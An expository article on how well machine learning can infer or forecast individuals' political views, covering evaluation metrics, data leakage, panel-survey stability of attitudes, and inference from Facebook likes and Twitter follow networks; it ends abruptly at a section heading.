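# How well machine learning can forecast an individual's future political views

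## Inference, forecasts and the measures of success

People leave signs of their politics in what they like, read, write and share online. Machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) can estimate a person's views from those signs or from survey answers. Social scientists use such estimates to study voters, and political campaigns use them to decide whom to contact. Hare and Kutsuris explain in *Measuring Swing Voters with a Supervised Machine Learning Ensemble* (2023) that major campaigns routinely compute a support score for each voter and often target people with middling scores, whom they consider persuadable. Researchers call nearly all of this "prediction", though the tasks vary widely in difficulty.

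Inference means estimating the views a person holds when researchers collect the data. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) had the Facebook Likes and detailed profiles of more than 58,000 volunteers, and their model distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. They did not try to predict what the volunteers would think a year later.

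A forecast is an estimate of the views a person will hold at a stated later date, using only data from before that date. Hare and Kutsuris used Americans' answers to a December 2011 survey to estimate each person's probability of voting Republican in the November 2012 presidential election. Many voters already lean one way a year ahead, so much of this task is inferring their current leaning and assuming it will last.

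Forecasting a change of view means identifying in advance the people who will not keep their current view. Meneghetti, Mazzoni and Micera did this for members of the Italian parliament, predicting party switches with over 70% accuracy up to two months ahead. They used voting records, which are more detailed than the records most ordinary citizens produce, and found that future switchers agreed with their party's majority less and less before leaving.

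A study's title is a poor guide to whether it makes an inference or a forecast. *Predicting Voting Behavior Using Digital Trace Data* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2019) tracked the web browsing and app use of 1,991 Germans from 1 July to 31 October 2017. The federal election was on 24 September, so the study made an inference, using about five weeks of data from after the vote. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2021), a survey of research on reading people's positions from their online activity, separates views that a user has expressed from views that the user has not. But its unexpressed views include both opinions on topics the user has never discussed and opinions about events that have not happened yet, and only the latter require a forecast.

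### What counts as a political view

Kosinski and colleagues used party as the label for a person's political views. Bach and colleagues used the vote people reported after the election. Because Germany has many parties, they turned it into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a voter had chosen the AfD, a right-wing populist party. Other researchers use a left-right position, which in American work is usually liberal or conservative. Aldayel and Magdy deal with positions on single issues, where a person is in favor of a stated target, such as legal abortion, against it, or neither. Membership of an online community, such as regular posting in a partisan forum, can also serve as the label, though it shows whom a person associates with and only indirectly what they believe.

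All of these labels contain errors, which limit how well a model can appear to do. Bach and colleagues warn that people overreport having voted. In *Opinions are Made to be Changed*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2021) used hashtags to sort tweets on gender equality and healthcare into support and opposition, then checked 225 by hand and found that 11% took the opposite position. A model that identified every author's position correctly would score only about 89% against such labels. Emotional tone is an even worse indicator of political position. Aldayel and Magdy give the example of a tweet regretting Hillary Clinton's election defeat, which is sad in tone but favorable to Clinton.

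Forecasting individuals' views is also different from forecasting election results. According to the literature review in *Parsimonious data*, a study of Facebook likes and voting in multiparty systems, most election research with online data has tried to predict totals, and fewer studies have tried to predict individuals. Totals are easier to get right, since mistakes about individuals can cancel out.

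### Training, testing and splitting the data

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Bach and colleagues built theirs in the standard way. For each person they had a label (voted for the AfD or not) and 11,999 inputs, most of them the time that person had spent on a particular website or app. They drew 75% of the people at random as a training set. Their model was a long chain of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. They chose its settings by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the training set into ten parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. They then refitted the model with the best settings on the whole training set and tested it on the remaining 25% of people. Testing on people left out of the training set matters because a model with 12,000 inputs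 and about 1,500 examples can easily memorize the examples.

A split by person trains on some people and tests on others, which shows whether patterns found in one group hold for other people in the same period. A split by date trains on earlier data and tests on later data, which shows whether the patterns last. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, treat a mistake in either split as leakage, meaning that the test contains a relationship the model could not use in practice. They gathered reviews from 17 fields reporting errors in 329 papers, and found leakage in every field. If a study claims to forecast the future, no test data may predate the training data, and if it claims to work on strangers, nobody may appear in both sets. However, a platform that only wants to forecast its existing users can fairly test on people who are also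 in its training data.

A test on later data can still include users the model saw in training. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), on predicting how far content spreads through a network, compares several ways of splitting data into training and test sets. Its date-ordered split deliberately keeps users and items from the training data in the test data, while its split by user excludes users seen in training. On one dataset, of physics papers and their citations, every method scored better under a random split than under the date-ordered one, often by a large margin. The size of the gap varied between datasets.

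Alkhalifa and colleagues trained classifiers on political tweets from one year between 2014 and 2019 and tested them on each later year. After five years, their basic classifier had lost 15% of its F1 score (a measure defined below) on gender equality and 18% on healthcare, partly because the vocabulary of the debate had changed. Splitting the data by date shows how well a classifier works on later tweets, but it does not test forecasting, because the classifier still reads the tweets from the test year to label them.

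In a real forecast, both the person's data and the outcomes used to train the model must predate the outcome being predicted. Hare and Kutsuris meet the first condition. They trained on 8,395 respondents and tested on 4,519 others, using only inputs from December 2011. But the training outcomes, which record who wavered, date from 2012, so nobody could have fitted the model in December 2011. An additional check comes closer to a real forecast, because higher scores from the same model also went with more party switching at the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections.

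### The measures

Suppose the aim is to find members of some target group, such as AfD voters. Call the members a model correctly identifies true positives (TP), the outsiders it wrongly includes false positives (FP), the members it misses false negatives (FN), and the outsiders it correctly leaves out true negatives (TN). Accuracy is the share of all $N$ people whom the model classifies correctly:

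$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{N}$$

The majority baseline is the accuracy reached by always guessing the most common category. In the test set of Bach and colleagues, 87% of voters had chosen a party other than the AfD, so always guessing "another party" would be 87% accurate. Their best AfD model reached 80.7%. Every model they built, for every political outcome, was less accurate than its majority baseline, which ranged from 84% to 93%. They had set the cut-off to identify more of the minority category, which lowers accuracy, and accuracy alone cannot show whether that trade-off was worthwhile.

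Precision is the share of the people a model flags who really belong to the group, and recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of the group that it finds. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

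The same AfD model had a precision of 0.278 and a recall of 0.306, which gives an F1 of 0.291. About 28 of every 100 people it flagged had voted for the AfD, and it missed about seven in ten of the party's voters.

Most classifiers give each person a score, and the measures so far depend on where the researcher draws the line. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a model ranks a random member of the target group above a random non-member:

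$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{member}} > s_{\text{non-member}})$$

where $s$ is the score and ties count half. Chance gives 0.5. In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, an algorithm looking at pairs of dating-site photographs, one of a conservative and one of a liberal, picked correctly 72% of the time. The 85% that Kosinski and colleagues obtained from Likes is likewise a success rate over pairs. Neither figure is the share of people whom the model would label correctly in a real population, a distinction that matters most when the group is rare. Differences in AUC that look tiny can still matter. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that ignoring time order inflated AUC by 0.023 on average on datasets that really drift over time, and by almost nothing on datasets that do not.

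When the outcome is a position on a scale, researchers often report the correlation between estimates $x$ and true values $y$:

$$r = \frac{\text{cov}(x,y)}{\sigma_x \sigma_y}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Here too the word "accuracy" misleads. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, report an "accuracy" of up to $r = 0.43$ for income. Nobody should read that as 43% correct. Squared, it means that the estimates account for about 18% of the variation in income between people.

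Calibration concerns whether stated probabilities can be taken at face value. Among people to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% chance of switching party, about 10% do switch. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the probability $p_i$ and what happened, $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Poor calibration raises it, and so does an inability to tell people apart.

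### A thousand voters

If 900 of 1,000 voters keep their party at the next election and 100 switch, the no-change baseline, which forecasts that everyone will vote as they did before, is 90% accurate but finds none of the switchers. Two models that are each 88% accurate would both score below this baseline.

| | No-change baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged as switchers | 0 | 30 | 140 |
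| Real switchers among them | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| Precision | undefined | 17% | 43% |
| Recall | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Model A is nearly worthless because it flags 30 people and catches five switchers, while flagging 30 people at random would catch three. Model B flags 140 people and catches 60 switchers, while flagging 140 at random would catch 14. A campaign would pay for Model B despite its 88% accuracy, unless those 60 had already told a canvasser that they were wavering, because the campaign would then learn little from the model.

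The skill score puts a model and its baseline on one scale:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{baseline's error}}$$

A perfect model has a skill of 1, a model that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. Both models get 12% of voters wrong and the baseline gets 10% wrong, so both have a skill of $1 - 0.12/0.10 = -0.2$. This correctly shows that they make more mistakes than the baseline, but it counts every mistake the same.

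The two models score differently when they forecast probabilities instead. In this comparison, each model gives its flagged voters, and everyone else, a probability of switching equal to the true share of switchers in that group: 43% and 4.7% for Model B, 17% and 9.8% for Model A. The no-change forecast, restated as a 0% chance for everybody, has a Brier score of 0.100. A flat 10% for everybody does better, at 0.090, so it is the baseline. Model B scores 0.072, a skill of 0.20 relative to that baseline. Model A's skill is zero to two decimal places.

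Hare and Kutsuris had nearly this problem, with 13% swing voters in their test set. They defined swing voters as people who changed party between 2008 and 2012, or who voted the same way twice but were undecided or meant to defect at some point in the campaign. Their model was 90% accurate against a majority baseline of 87%, with an AUC of 0.90, a recall of 0.57 and a Brier skill score of 0.33. Based on their rounded rates, slightly over 60% of the people it flagged were swing voters. When they limited the inputs to basic demographics and political knowledge and interest, the AUC was still 0.74, but the skill score was −0.02, slightly worse than the reference forecast.

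F1 can also overstate a model's forecasting skill. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to anyone who changes their mind. They cut each discussion off partway and had two versions of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, estimate the chance of a badge. After the researchers rescaled its outputs, the larger version had an F1 of 0.776 but a Brier skill score of −0.030, slightly worse than the reference forecast. Their figures imply a Brier score of about 0.231 for the reference forecast, which is what a constant forecast would get if the more common outcome occurred about 64% of the time. If that outcome was the badge, a program that answered "yes" to every discussion would also get an F1 of about 0.78.

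Even a simple baseline can be hard to beat. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a language model estimated individuals' answers to four questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. On a scale where 100 means no error, it scored 75.3, while giving everyone the average answer scored 76.6, so the model's skill was about −0.06. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) tests forecasts of change more strictly, though for economic sentiment and not politics. It surveyed the same Americans three times, registered its main outcome in advance, and compared its forecasts with no change, with a model in which extreme answers drift back towards the average, and with 1,000 placebo runs. The placebo runs shuffled the simulated personas among people with similar starting sentiment, to test whether the forecasts contained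 anything specific to the person.

Real voters switch less often than those in the invented example. Pew Research Center's *How Changes in Turnout and Vote Choice Powered Trump’s Victory in 2024* draws on a panel of about 9,000 eligible adults. Of Donald Trump's 2020 voters, 3% switched to Kamala Harris in 2024 and 11% did not vote; of Joe Biden's, 5% switched to Trump and 15% did not vote. The no-change baseline is therefore right for about 97% of Trump's earlier voters and 94% of Biden's if nonvoters are excluded, or 85% and 79% if not voting counts as a change. Some of the change recorded in surveys is noise. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports a comparison in which 8.1% of human answers crossed the midpoint of the scale within ten days.

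## How stable political views are in panel surveys

The more stable people's answers are, the more accurate the no-change baseline is. Panel surveys measure that stability by asking the same people the same questions in several rounds, or waves, often years apart. On many policy questions, people often contradict the answers they gave two years earlier, but very few seem to change their minds permanently.

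### Changing answers and changing minds

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse started the debate over how stable political views are, using interviews with the same Americans from 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 if they had answered by flipping a coin. Party identification, meaning whether people think of themselves as Democrats or Republicans, was much more stable. Its correlation between 1958 and 1960 was about 0.7, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the policy questions.

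Converse also found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their opinions, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that, on any given issue, some people had fixed opinions, while everyone else had no real opinion and answered more or less at random. This model fitted the data almost perfectly on one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. It fitted the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who really had changed their minds.

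If a share $c$ of respondents always gives the same answer and everyone else picks a side at random with equal odds, the share on the same side in both surveys is $c + (1-c)/2$. Setting that equal to 13/20 gives $c = 0.3$. On this reading, seven in ten people have no view on the question to forecast.

Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that the inconsistency in the earlier data came mostly from the survey questions. Their wording and answer categories are vague, so a person with a steady opinion can choose "agree" one year and "disagree" another. When Achen estimated and corrected for this vagueness, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

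If Achen is right and the errors are unrelated from one question to the next, averaging several questions on the same topic should cancel most of them. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder tried this in 2008. The averaged scores were much steadier than single answers, and they concluded that most Americans do have stable opinions on broad issue areas. The standard formula for the gain is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

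where $r$ is the correlation between answers to one question in two waves and $k$ is the number of questions averaged. With $r = 0.3$ and ten questions, the correlation rises to 0.81.

Converse's model also gives this number if the same 30% of people hold firm on all ten questions and the other 70% flip coins. With answers coded as +1 or −1, a coin-flipper's average over ten questions has a variance of 0.1, compared with 1 for a single answer, so the correlation between waves is $0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1) = 0.81$. The averages are very stable even though most people have no opinion. A high correlation between averaged scores cannot settle the dispute, but forecasters still have a good reason to ask ten questions instead of one.

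Converse found that people who had brought up a topic unprompted were nearly as stable in their views on it as in their party identification. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991) found that older respondents and those with less schooling gave the least reliable answers. Both results suggest that some people have less of an opinion to report. But in the human data behind *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, weaker partisans repeated their answers as consistently as strong ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that indifference to politics produces random answers.

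### How rare lasting change is

Kiley and Vaisey (2020) revisited Converse's odd result in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. They used 183 questions on attitudes and behavior, far more than Converse had, from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey followed three panels, interviewing each person three times at two-year intervals.

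They compared two accounts of how people arrive at an answer. Under "active updating", people start from their last position and adjust it, and the adjustment sticks. Under "settled dispositions", each person has a fixed baseline and drifts back to it after any departure. To tell these apart, Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \phi\beta\, y_2 + (1-\phi)\beta\, y_1$$

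Here $\beta$ measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and $\phi$ is the weight on the more recent of those two. If people update and report their views without error, $\phi$ is close to 1. If they have fixed baselines, $\phi$ is 0.5, because the older answer is as informative as the newer one.

Most estimates of $\phi$ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 items, about 40%.

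One question asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If all of them had fixed baselines, about half, or 129, should have kept the new answer in the third wave, since that answer would be equally likely to match either of the first two. Instead, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people, under 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This is probably a little low. If real changers always keep their new answer and only the rest split evenly, 37 people, or 1.6%, really changed. That is still very few, and this item was in the top quarter for updating. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, most items showed lasting change in under 1% of people over two years, and none in more than 5%.

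Vaisey and Kiley then tried a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They analyzed each item separately in each panel, which gave 536 datasets, and compared models with and without updating on all three answers instead of only the last. The comparison favored the model without updating in 71% of the datasets and the model with updating in 16%, and was too close to call in the rest. Only reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home favored updating in every panel. The gun item is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it, so changes in that answer should persist.

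For most attitudes, the best guess at a person's next answer is the average of all their earlier answers, with no extra weight on the latest one. Some political attitudes are exceptions. All six questions on gay rights showed updating, in years when leading Democrats, including President Obama, came out in favor of gay marriage. Support for legalizing marijuana also rose, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute most of that change to younger generations replacing older ones. Confidence in the leadership of the executive branch had the highest $\phi$ of all, mainly because of the panel in which the president changed between the first and second waves, so respondents were rating a different president.

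Their first test also does not detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction, because the constant $\alpha$ absorbs it. After such a shift, a forecaster could rank people correctly from most to least supportive and still get many of their answers wrong.

### Party identification

Party identification, the view that most forecasters care about, had the most lasting change of all the political items that Kiley and Vaisey tested, but also some of the most consistent answers. Few people switch party, and those who do tend not to switch back. After the age of 30, people's answers about whether they are liberal or conservative fluctuate, but the changes do not last. It therefore makes sense to give more weight to the latest answer for party and to average the old answers for ideology.

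*Partisan Stability During Turbulent Times* (Green and Platzman, 2022) found that Americans' party identification was at least as stable from 2011 to 2020, under Obama and Trump, as in panels going back to the 1950s. The parties' changing positions could have loosened party ties in this period, but growing dislike between their supporters could have preserved them. The study used three panels that repeatedly placed people on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican, and it separated real change from measurement error. In the largest panel, 4,013 people answered in all six waves, and their average position on a scale from −3 to +3 moved only from −0.19 to −0.15 over about seven years.

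Many people dropped out. The other two panels had over a thousand respondents in most waves, but only 365 and 445 people answered in all six waves that Green and Platzman compared. In the panel with the most consistent sampling, younger, poorer and non-white respondents were more likely to miss waves. Green and Platzman conclude that dropout made little difference, because the overall balance between the parties looked the same in their panels as in Gallup's separate polls. That match is better evidence about totals than about individuals, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in a total, and young people, who were more likely to miss waves, have the least settled views.

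Pew Research Center's *Partisan Identification Is ‘Sticky,’ but About 10% Switched Parties* reports a seemingly higher rate, with about one person in ten switching over a single year in the mid-2010s. Some of these people will later switch back, and others may have answered carelessly, so multiplying the one-year figure by ten would not give the change over a decade. Green and Platzman conclude that substantial change is rare within one campaign or presidential term but common over a lifetime.

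### From youth into adulthood

Kiley and Vaisey found at least some lasting change in people's views on 108 survey items, and tested whether younger people changed more. The age difference was consistent for only 22 items. Younger people changed more on most of these, and on several, including political ideology and whether people can be trusted, there was no evidence of lasting change after age 30. People over 30 changed more on the other eight. One of these was whether aging parents should live with their children, perhaps because younger people had not yet had to think about it.

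The General Social Survey interviews nobody under 18, so it cannot show how political views develop before then. *Politics Across Generations*, which uses four waves of interviews with three generations of American families, found that parents mattered a great deal to their children's politics, especially in families that often talked about politics. This was as true of people who grew up in the 1990s as of those who grew up in the 1960s. A parent's views are therefore useful for forecasting the future views of a teenager, whose own answers are a poor guide.

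Researchers also disagree about how settled adults' views are. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) argues that adults seem stable partly because many panels are short. It uses six long-running panels to study lasting change after major life transitions, and proposes a model in which early experience has a strong, lasting influence but adults can still adapt. Both sides could be right, because slow change can be hard to see over a few years but add up over decades.

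### How far a present answer can reach

Suppose that an answer $y_t$ is a person's true view $T_t$ plus random error. The reliability $\rho$ of a question is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true differences between people. Let $s$ be the yearly stability, meaning the correlation between true views one year apart. If change accumulates at a steady rate, true views $t$ years apart correlate at $s^t$. Random errors add variation to the answers but no correlation between them, so

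$$\text{corr}(y_0, y_t) = \frac{s^t\,\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(y)} = \rho\, s^t$$

A forecaster who somehow knew the person's true present view would do better, because only the later answer would then contain error:

$$\text{corr}(T_0, y_t) = \sqrt{\rho}\; s^t$$

Reliability varies a lot between questions. Kiley and Vaisey cite earlier estimates above 0.9 for gun ownership and perhaps as low as 0.5 for confidence in the leaders of major companies. The table uses an illustrative yearly stability of 0.98 throughout.

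| Years ahead | One present answer, $\rho = 0.8$ | True present view, $\rho = 0.8$ | One present answer, $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

One answer to a fairly good question has a correlation of 0.65 with the person's view ten years later, and perfect knowledge of their present view raises it to 0.73. If views follow a bell curve and the question splits the public evenly into supporters and opponents, a forecaster would predict a person's side ten years later correctly about 73% of the time from the single answer and about 76% of the time from perfect knowledge. A system that inferred people's present views perfectly from their online activity would therefore be only about three percentage points more accurate than a forecast based on asking them once.

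Even someone who knew a person's true future view could not predict the random error in that person's future answer. When the reliability of the answers is 0.8, the correlation between forecast and answer therefore cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$. For the same reason, researchers score digital twins (language models that answer as a particular real person would) against how consistently that person repeats their own answers.

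The same numbers help explain why Kiley and Vaisey found so little change. With a yearly stability of 0.98, the correlation falls only from 0.77 to 0.74 between two and four years, a gap that is easy to miss in a sample of a couple of thousand people. At that stability, their equation gives a $\phi$ of about 0.58 for a question with a reliability of 0.8 and about 0.53 for one with a reliability of 0.5, and most of their estimates were in this range. Over forty years, the same slow drift would still reduce the correlation by more than half.

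However, the evidence does not show that views drift this way. If people have fixed baselines, $s$ is 1 and the correlation never falls. Yearly stability is probably lower for people in their early twenties and higher for those over 30, and a political realignment could change many people's views at once. Any ten-year figure is an extrapolation from much shorter panels.

The ceiling also applies only to forecasts based solely on a person's current position. A forecaster who can tell which people are likely to move, and in which direction, can exceed it.

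### Machine learning on survey answers

The best survey evidence that machine learning can find the people likely to change comes from the swing-voter model trained on answers from December 2011. A simpler statistical model, which added up the effect of each input separately, found only 22% of the swing voters in the test set, well under half as many as the full model, and its Brier skill score was about half as high. The difference probably comes from combinations of inputs. For example, a Republican who favors strict environmental rules, or a Democrat who opposes them, is under pressure from two sides, which can't be detected from party or policy view alone.

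To see which inputs mattered, the researchers scrambled them one at a time and measured how much worse the forecasts became. Party identification was the most important single input, accounting for 18% to 30% of the total loss in forecast quality, depending on the measure. Ideology and policy attitudes together accounted for 34% to 45%.

Demographics improved the forecasts much less than party and policy answers did. The model limited to basic demographics had no skill at estimating probabilities, and it improved only slightly when the researchers added details that a campaign could get from consumer records, such as education and gun ownership. When they instead removed demographics from the full model and kept party and policy answers, the forecasts were about as good. A campaign that knows only a voter's age, race and neighborhood therefore has little idea whether that person will waver,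 even if it can guess which party they usually support.

The strength of people's attachment to a party can also change, even when they stay with the same party. *Understanding Changes in Partisan Strength*, a 2025 conference abstract by Shi, reports applying several machine-learning methods to waves 7–9 and 21–23 of the British Election Study, a large panel survey. Political engagement better predicted moderate changes, while extreme changes were associated with shifts in economic attitudes and policy preferences. The models performed better in the later waves, which Shi suggests is because the Brexit referendum was further in the past. The abstract gives no accuracy figures. If the shifts in economic attitudes happened at the same time as the change in partisan strength, they would help explain the change but could not be used to forecast it.

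*Have the US Partisans Become More Predictable?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies machine learning to the General Social Survey from 1988 to 2024. With about 185 variables per person on average, the AUC for telling Democrats from Republicans rose from 0.692 in 1988 to 0.915 in 2024. Attitudes on a fairly small set of contested issues contributed most.

This is inference, because the survey recorded the attitudes and the party in the same interview. The rise shows that Americans' opinions now match their party much more closely, so a researcher who does not know someone's party can infer it quite well from their other answers. It is not evidence that anyone's party in 2024 was easier to predict in 2014. A forecaster who already knows a person's party gains nothing from inferring it, and would need to use the other 185 answers as the swing-voter model does, to find people whose opinions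 no longer fit their party.

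## Inferring present views from likes, networks and text

Digital traces, the records that online activity leaves behind, let researchers estimate the political views of people who have not been surveyed. Researchers have worked mainly with what people like, whom they follow and what they write. They always need some people whose politics they already know, either to train a model or to check its estimates, and how they find those people has a large effect on how accurate the results look.

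### Likes

The best-known study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, started from a table with a row for each of 58,466 volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 things that people could "like" on Facebook, such as a band, a brand or a public figure. A cell held 1 if the person had liked that thing and 0 if not. The table recorded about 10 million likes, so more than 99% of its cells were 0.

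Only 9,752 of the volunteers had a usable political label, which came from their Facebook profiles. To keep a model with 55,814 inputs from memorizing so few people, Kosinski and colleagues first compressed the table, using singular value decomposition, a standard technique that looks for groups of likes that tend to occur together:

$$M \approx U_k\, \Sigma_k V_k^{\top}$$

$M$ is the full table and $k$ is the number of patterns kept, here 100. Each column of $V_k$ describes one pattern as a set of weights on the likes, $\Sigma_k$ contains the strength of each pattern, and each row of $U_k$ shows how well one person fits each pattern. If people who like one country singer tend to like a dozen others, a single pattern can represent all of those singers. This step doesn't use any data on people's politics.

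Each person now had 100 numbers, $C_1$ to $C_{100}$, in place of 55,814. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then estimated the person's politics:

$$P(\text{Democrat}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b_1 C_1 + \dots + b_{100} C_{100})}}$$

In ten-fold cross-validation, the model reached the famous 85%, which is an AUC of 0.85.

If the scores of each group follow a bell curve and the two curves are equally wide, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to about 77% accuracy in a group split evenly between the parties. However, 65% of the labeled volunteers were liberal. (The paper describes the labels as "Liberal" and "Conservative", though it reports the result for Democrats and Republicans.) In a group with that split, under the same assumption, the best achievable accuracy would be about 79%, compared with 65% for always guessing "liberal".

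Some informative likes have no obvious connection to politics. For example, people who liked Hello Kitty were more likely to be Democrats. Others, such as liking Barack Obama, are openly political. The model used both kinds, so we can't tell from the 85% figure how well a person's taste in music or toys alone would predict their politics.

People also accumulate likes over years. Kosinski and colleagues suggested that relationship status was fairly hard to infer partly because it changes more than traits such as gender. Party should be hard to infer for the same reason when someone has recently switched, since a Democrat who becomes a Republican still has their old likes.

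#### One like of a politician's post

*Parsimonious data* tested a much more direct kind of like: likes on posts by Danish parties and politicians. The researchers surveyed 3,050 people, asked them to share their public Facebook identity, and matched the volunteers to a collection of these likes from January 2015 to 2017. This left 659 people who had liked at least one such post and intended to vote for one of the nine parties in Denmark's parliament.

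For comparison, the researchers also built a model from 19 survey features covering demographics, political values and opinions on current issues.

| Inputs | Correct party (of nine) | Correct side (left or right) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 survey features | 35.8% | 80.3% |
| Latest political like only | 43.9% | 81.3% |
| All political likes | 60.9% | 90.1% |
| All political likes, people with seven or more | 70.8% | 96% |

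A person's latest like predicted their party better than all the survey answers together. It was hardly any better at telling left from right, probably because opinions on issues already show which side someone is on, while a like of a politician's post also points to a particular party. Adding the survey answers to the full history of likes raised the share of correctly predicted parties only from 60.9% to 62.0%, which is within the margin of error, so the likes seem to contain most of the predictive information in the answers.

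The comparison slightly favors the likes. The paper's list of survey inputs does not mention the person's vote at the last election, which would probably have been a better predictor than anything on the list. The researchers also compare their results with a one-in-nine chance of guessing correctly, but the parties differ in size, so always guessing the largest would do better.

The last row of the table shows the effect of choosing whom to classify. The researchers narrowed the group further and used a simple rule that assigns each person to the party whose posts they liked most. Among people with at least seven likes, of which at least 80% went to one party, the rule was right 91% of the time. Only 153 of the 659 people met both conditions, and the 659 were about a fifth of those surveyed. That might be enough for a campaign, which can act on the easy cases and ignore the rest. The researchers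 counted 1.3 million Danes, 23% of the population, with at least one political like, and about a million with seven or more.

#### Lifestyle likes in Flanders

In a 2018 project in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, researchers examined how much people's Facebook likes reveal about their politics when political pages are excluded. More than 6,500 people shared the public pages they had liked and answered questions about their politics. The researchers grouped them as left, center or right, based on where they placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10, and by which of seven parties they supported. They trained logistic regressions to predict these groups from the likes, from survey answers and from both.

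Likes gave better predictions than survey answers, even with political pages excluded, and all likes combined with the survey answers gave the best predictions. The survey answers covered gender, age, education, media habits and interest in news and politics, but not opinions on issues, so they were a weaker baseline than the one in Denmark.

The pages classed as non-political included the left-leaning newspaper *De Morgen* and Amnesty International, which were among the strongest signs of a left-wing position. Liking *De Morgen* raised a person's odds of being on the left by almost 40%, other things being equal, which would move someone from a 50% chance to about 58%. Films and music were much weaker signs. Liking *The Hunger Games* raised the odds by 6%, which would move the same person from 50% to about 51.5%. When the researchers compared whole categories, using the same number of pages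 from each, films, sports and travel were the least informative, while arts and culture were fairly informative.

Lifestyle does help predict political views, but any single taste helps very little, so a model needs many of them to make a useful prediction. People in the center were the hardest to identify. Some of them probably chose the midpoint because they have no clear political position, which would leave little for a model to detect.

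### Networks

Liking a page costs nothing. Following a politician on Twitter (now X) costs a bit more, because that person's messages then compete for space with everything else the user wants to read. Barberá, in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together* (2015), used this to place ordinary users and politicians on a single left-right scale. The idea is that people prefer to follow politicians whose positions are close to their own:

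$$P(\text{user } i \text{ follows account } j) = \text{logit}^{-1}\!\left(\alpha_j + \beta_i - \gamma\,(\theta_i - \phi_j)^2\right)$$

The function $\text{logit}^{-1}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The user's position is $\theta_i$ and the account's is $\phi_j$. The last term lowers the chance of following as the distance between them grows, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly. The term $\alpha_j$ measures how popular the account is. Without it, the model could fit Obama's enormous following only by placing him close to everybody. The term $\beta_i$ similarly accounts for users who follow many political accounts because they are very interested in politics.

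If $\alpha_j + \beta_i = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, a user at the same position as the account has a 50% chance of following it. The chance falls to 27% at a distance of 1 and to under 2% at a distance of 2. Because the distance is squared, the model assigns a very low probability to following a distant account, so a few such follows can shift a person's estimated position a lot.

The model uses only who follows whom, not what anyone has said, and it doesn't need party labels for ordinary users. Follows alone don't fix the scale, because flipping left and right or stretching the whole line would leave the predictions unchanged. Barberá fixed the stretch by setting the average and spread of the positions, and the direction by starting the estimation with left-wing politicians at −1 and right-wing ones at +1. The choice of accounts also affects what the scale measures. With a list of musicians instead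 of politicians, the same formula would produce a scale of musical taste.

For the United States, the list contained 318 accounts of politicians, parties, media outlets and journalists. Estimating all the positions at once for hundreds of thousands of users would have been very slow, so the work had two stages. The first estimated the accounts' positions from 10,000 users who each followed at least ten of them. The second held those positions fixed and estimated each remaining user's position separately, which many processors can do in parallel.

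#### Checking the positions

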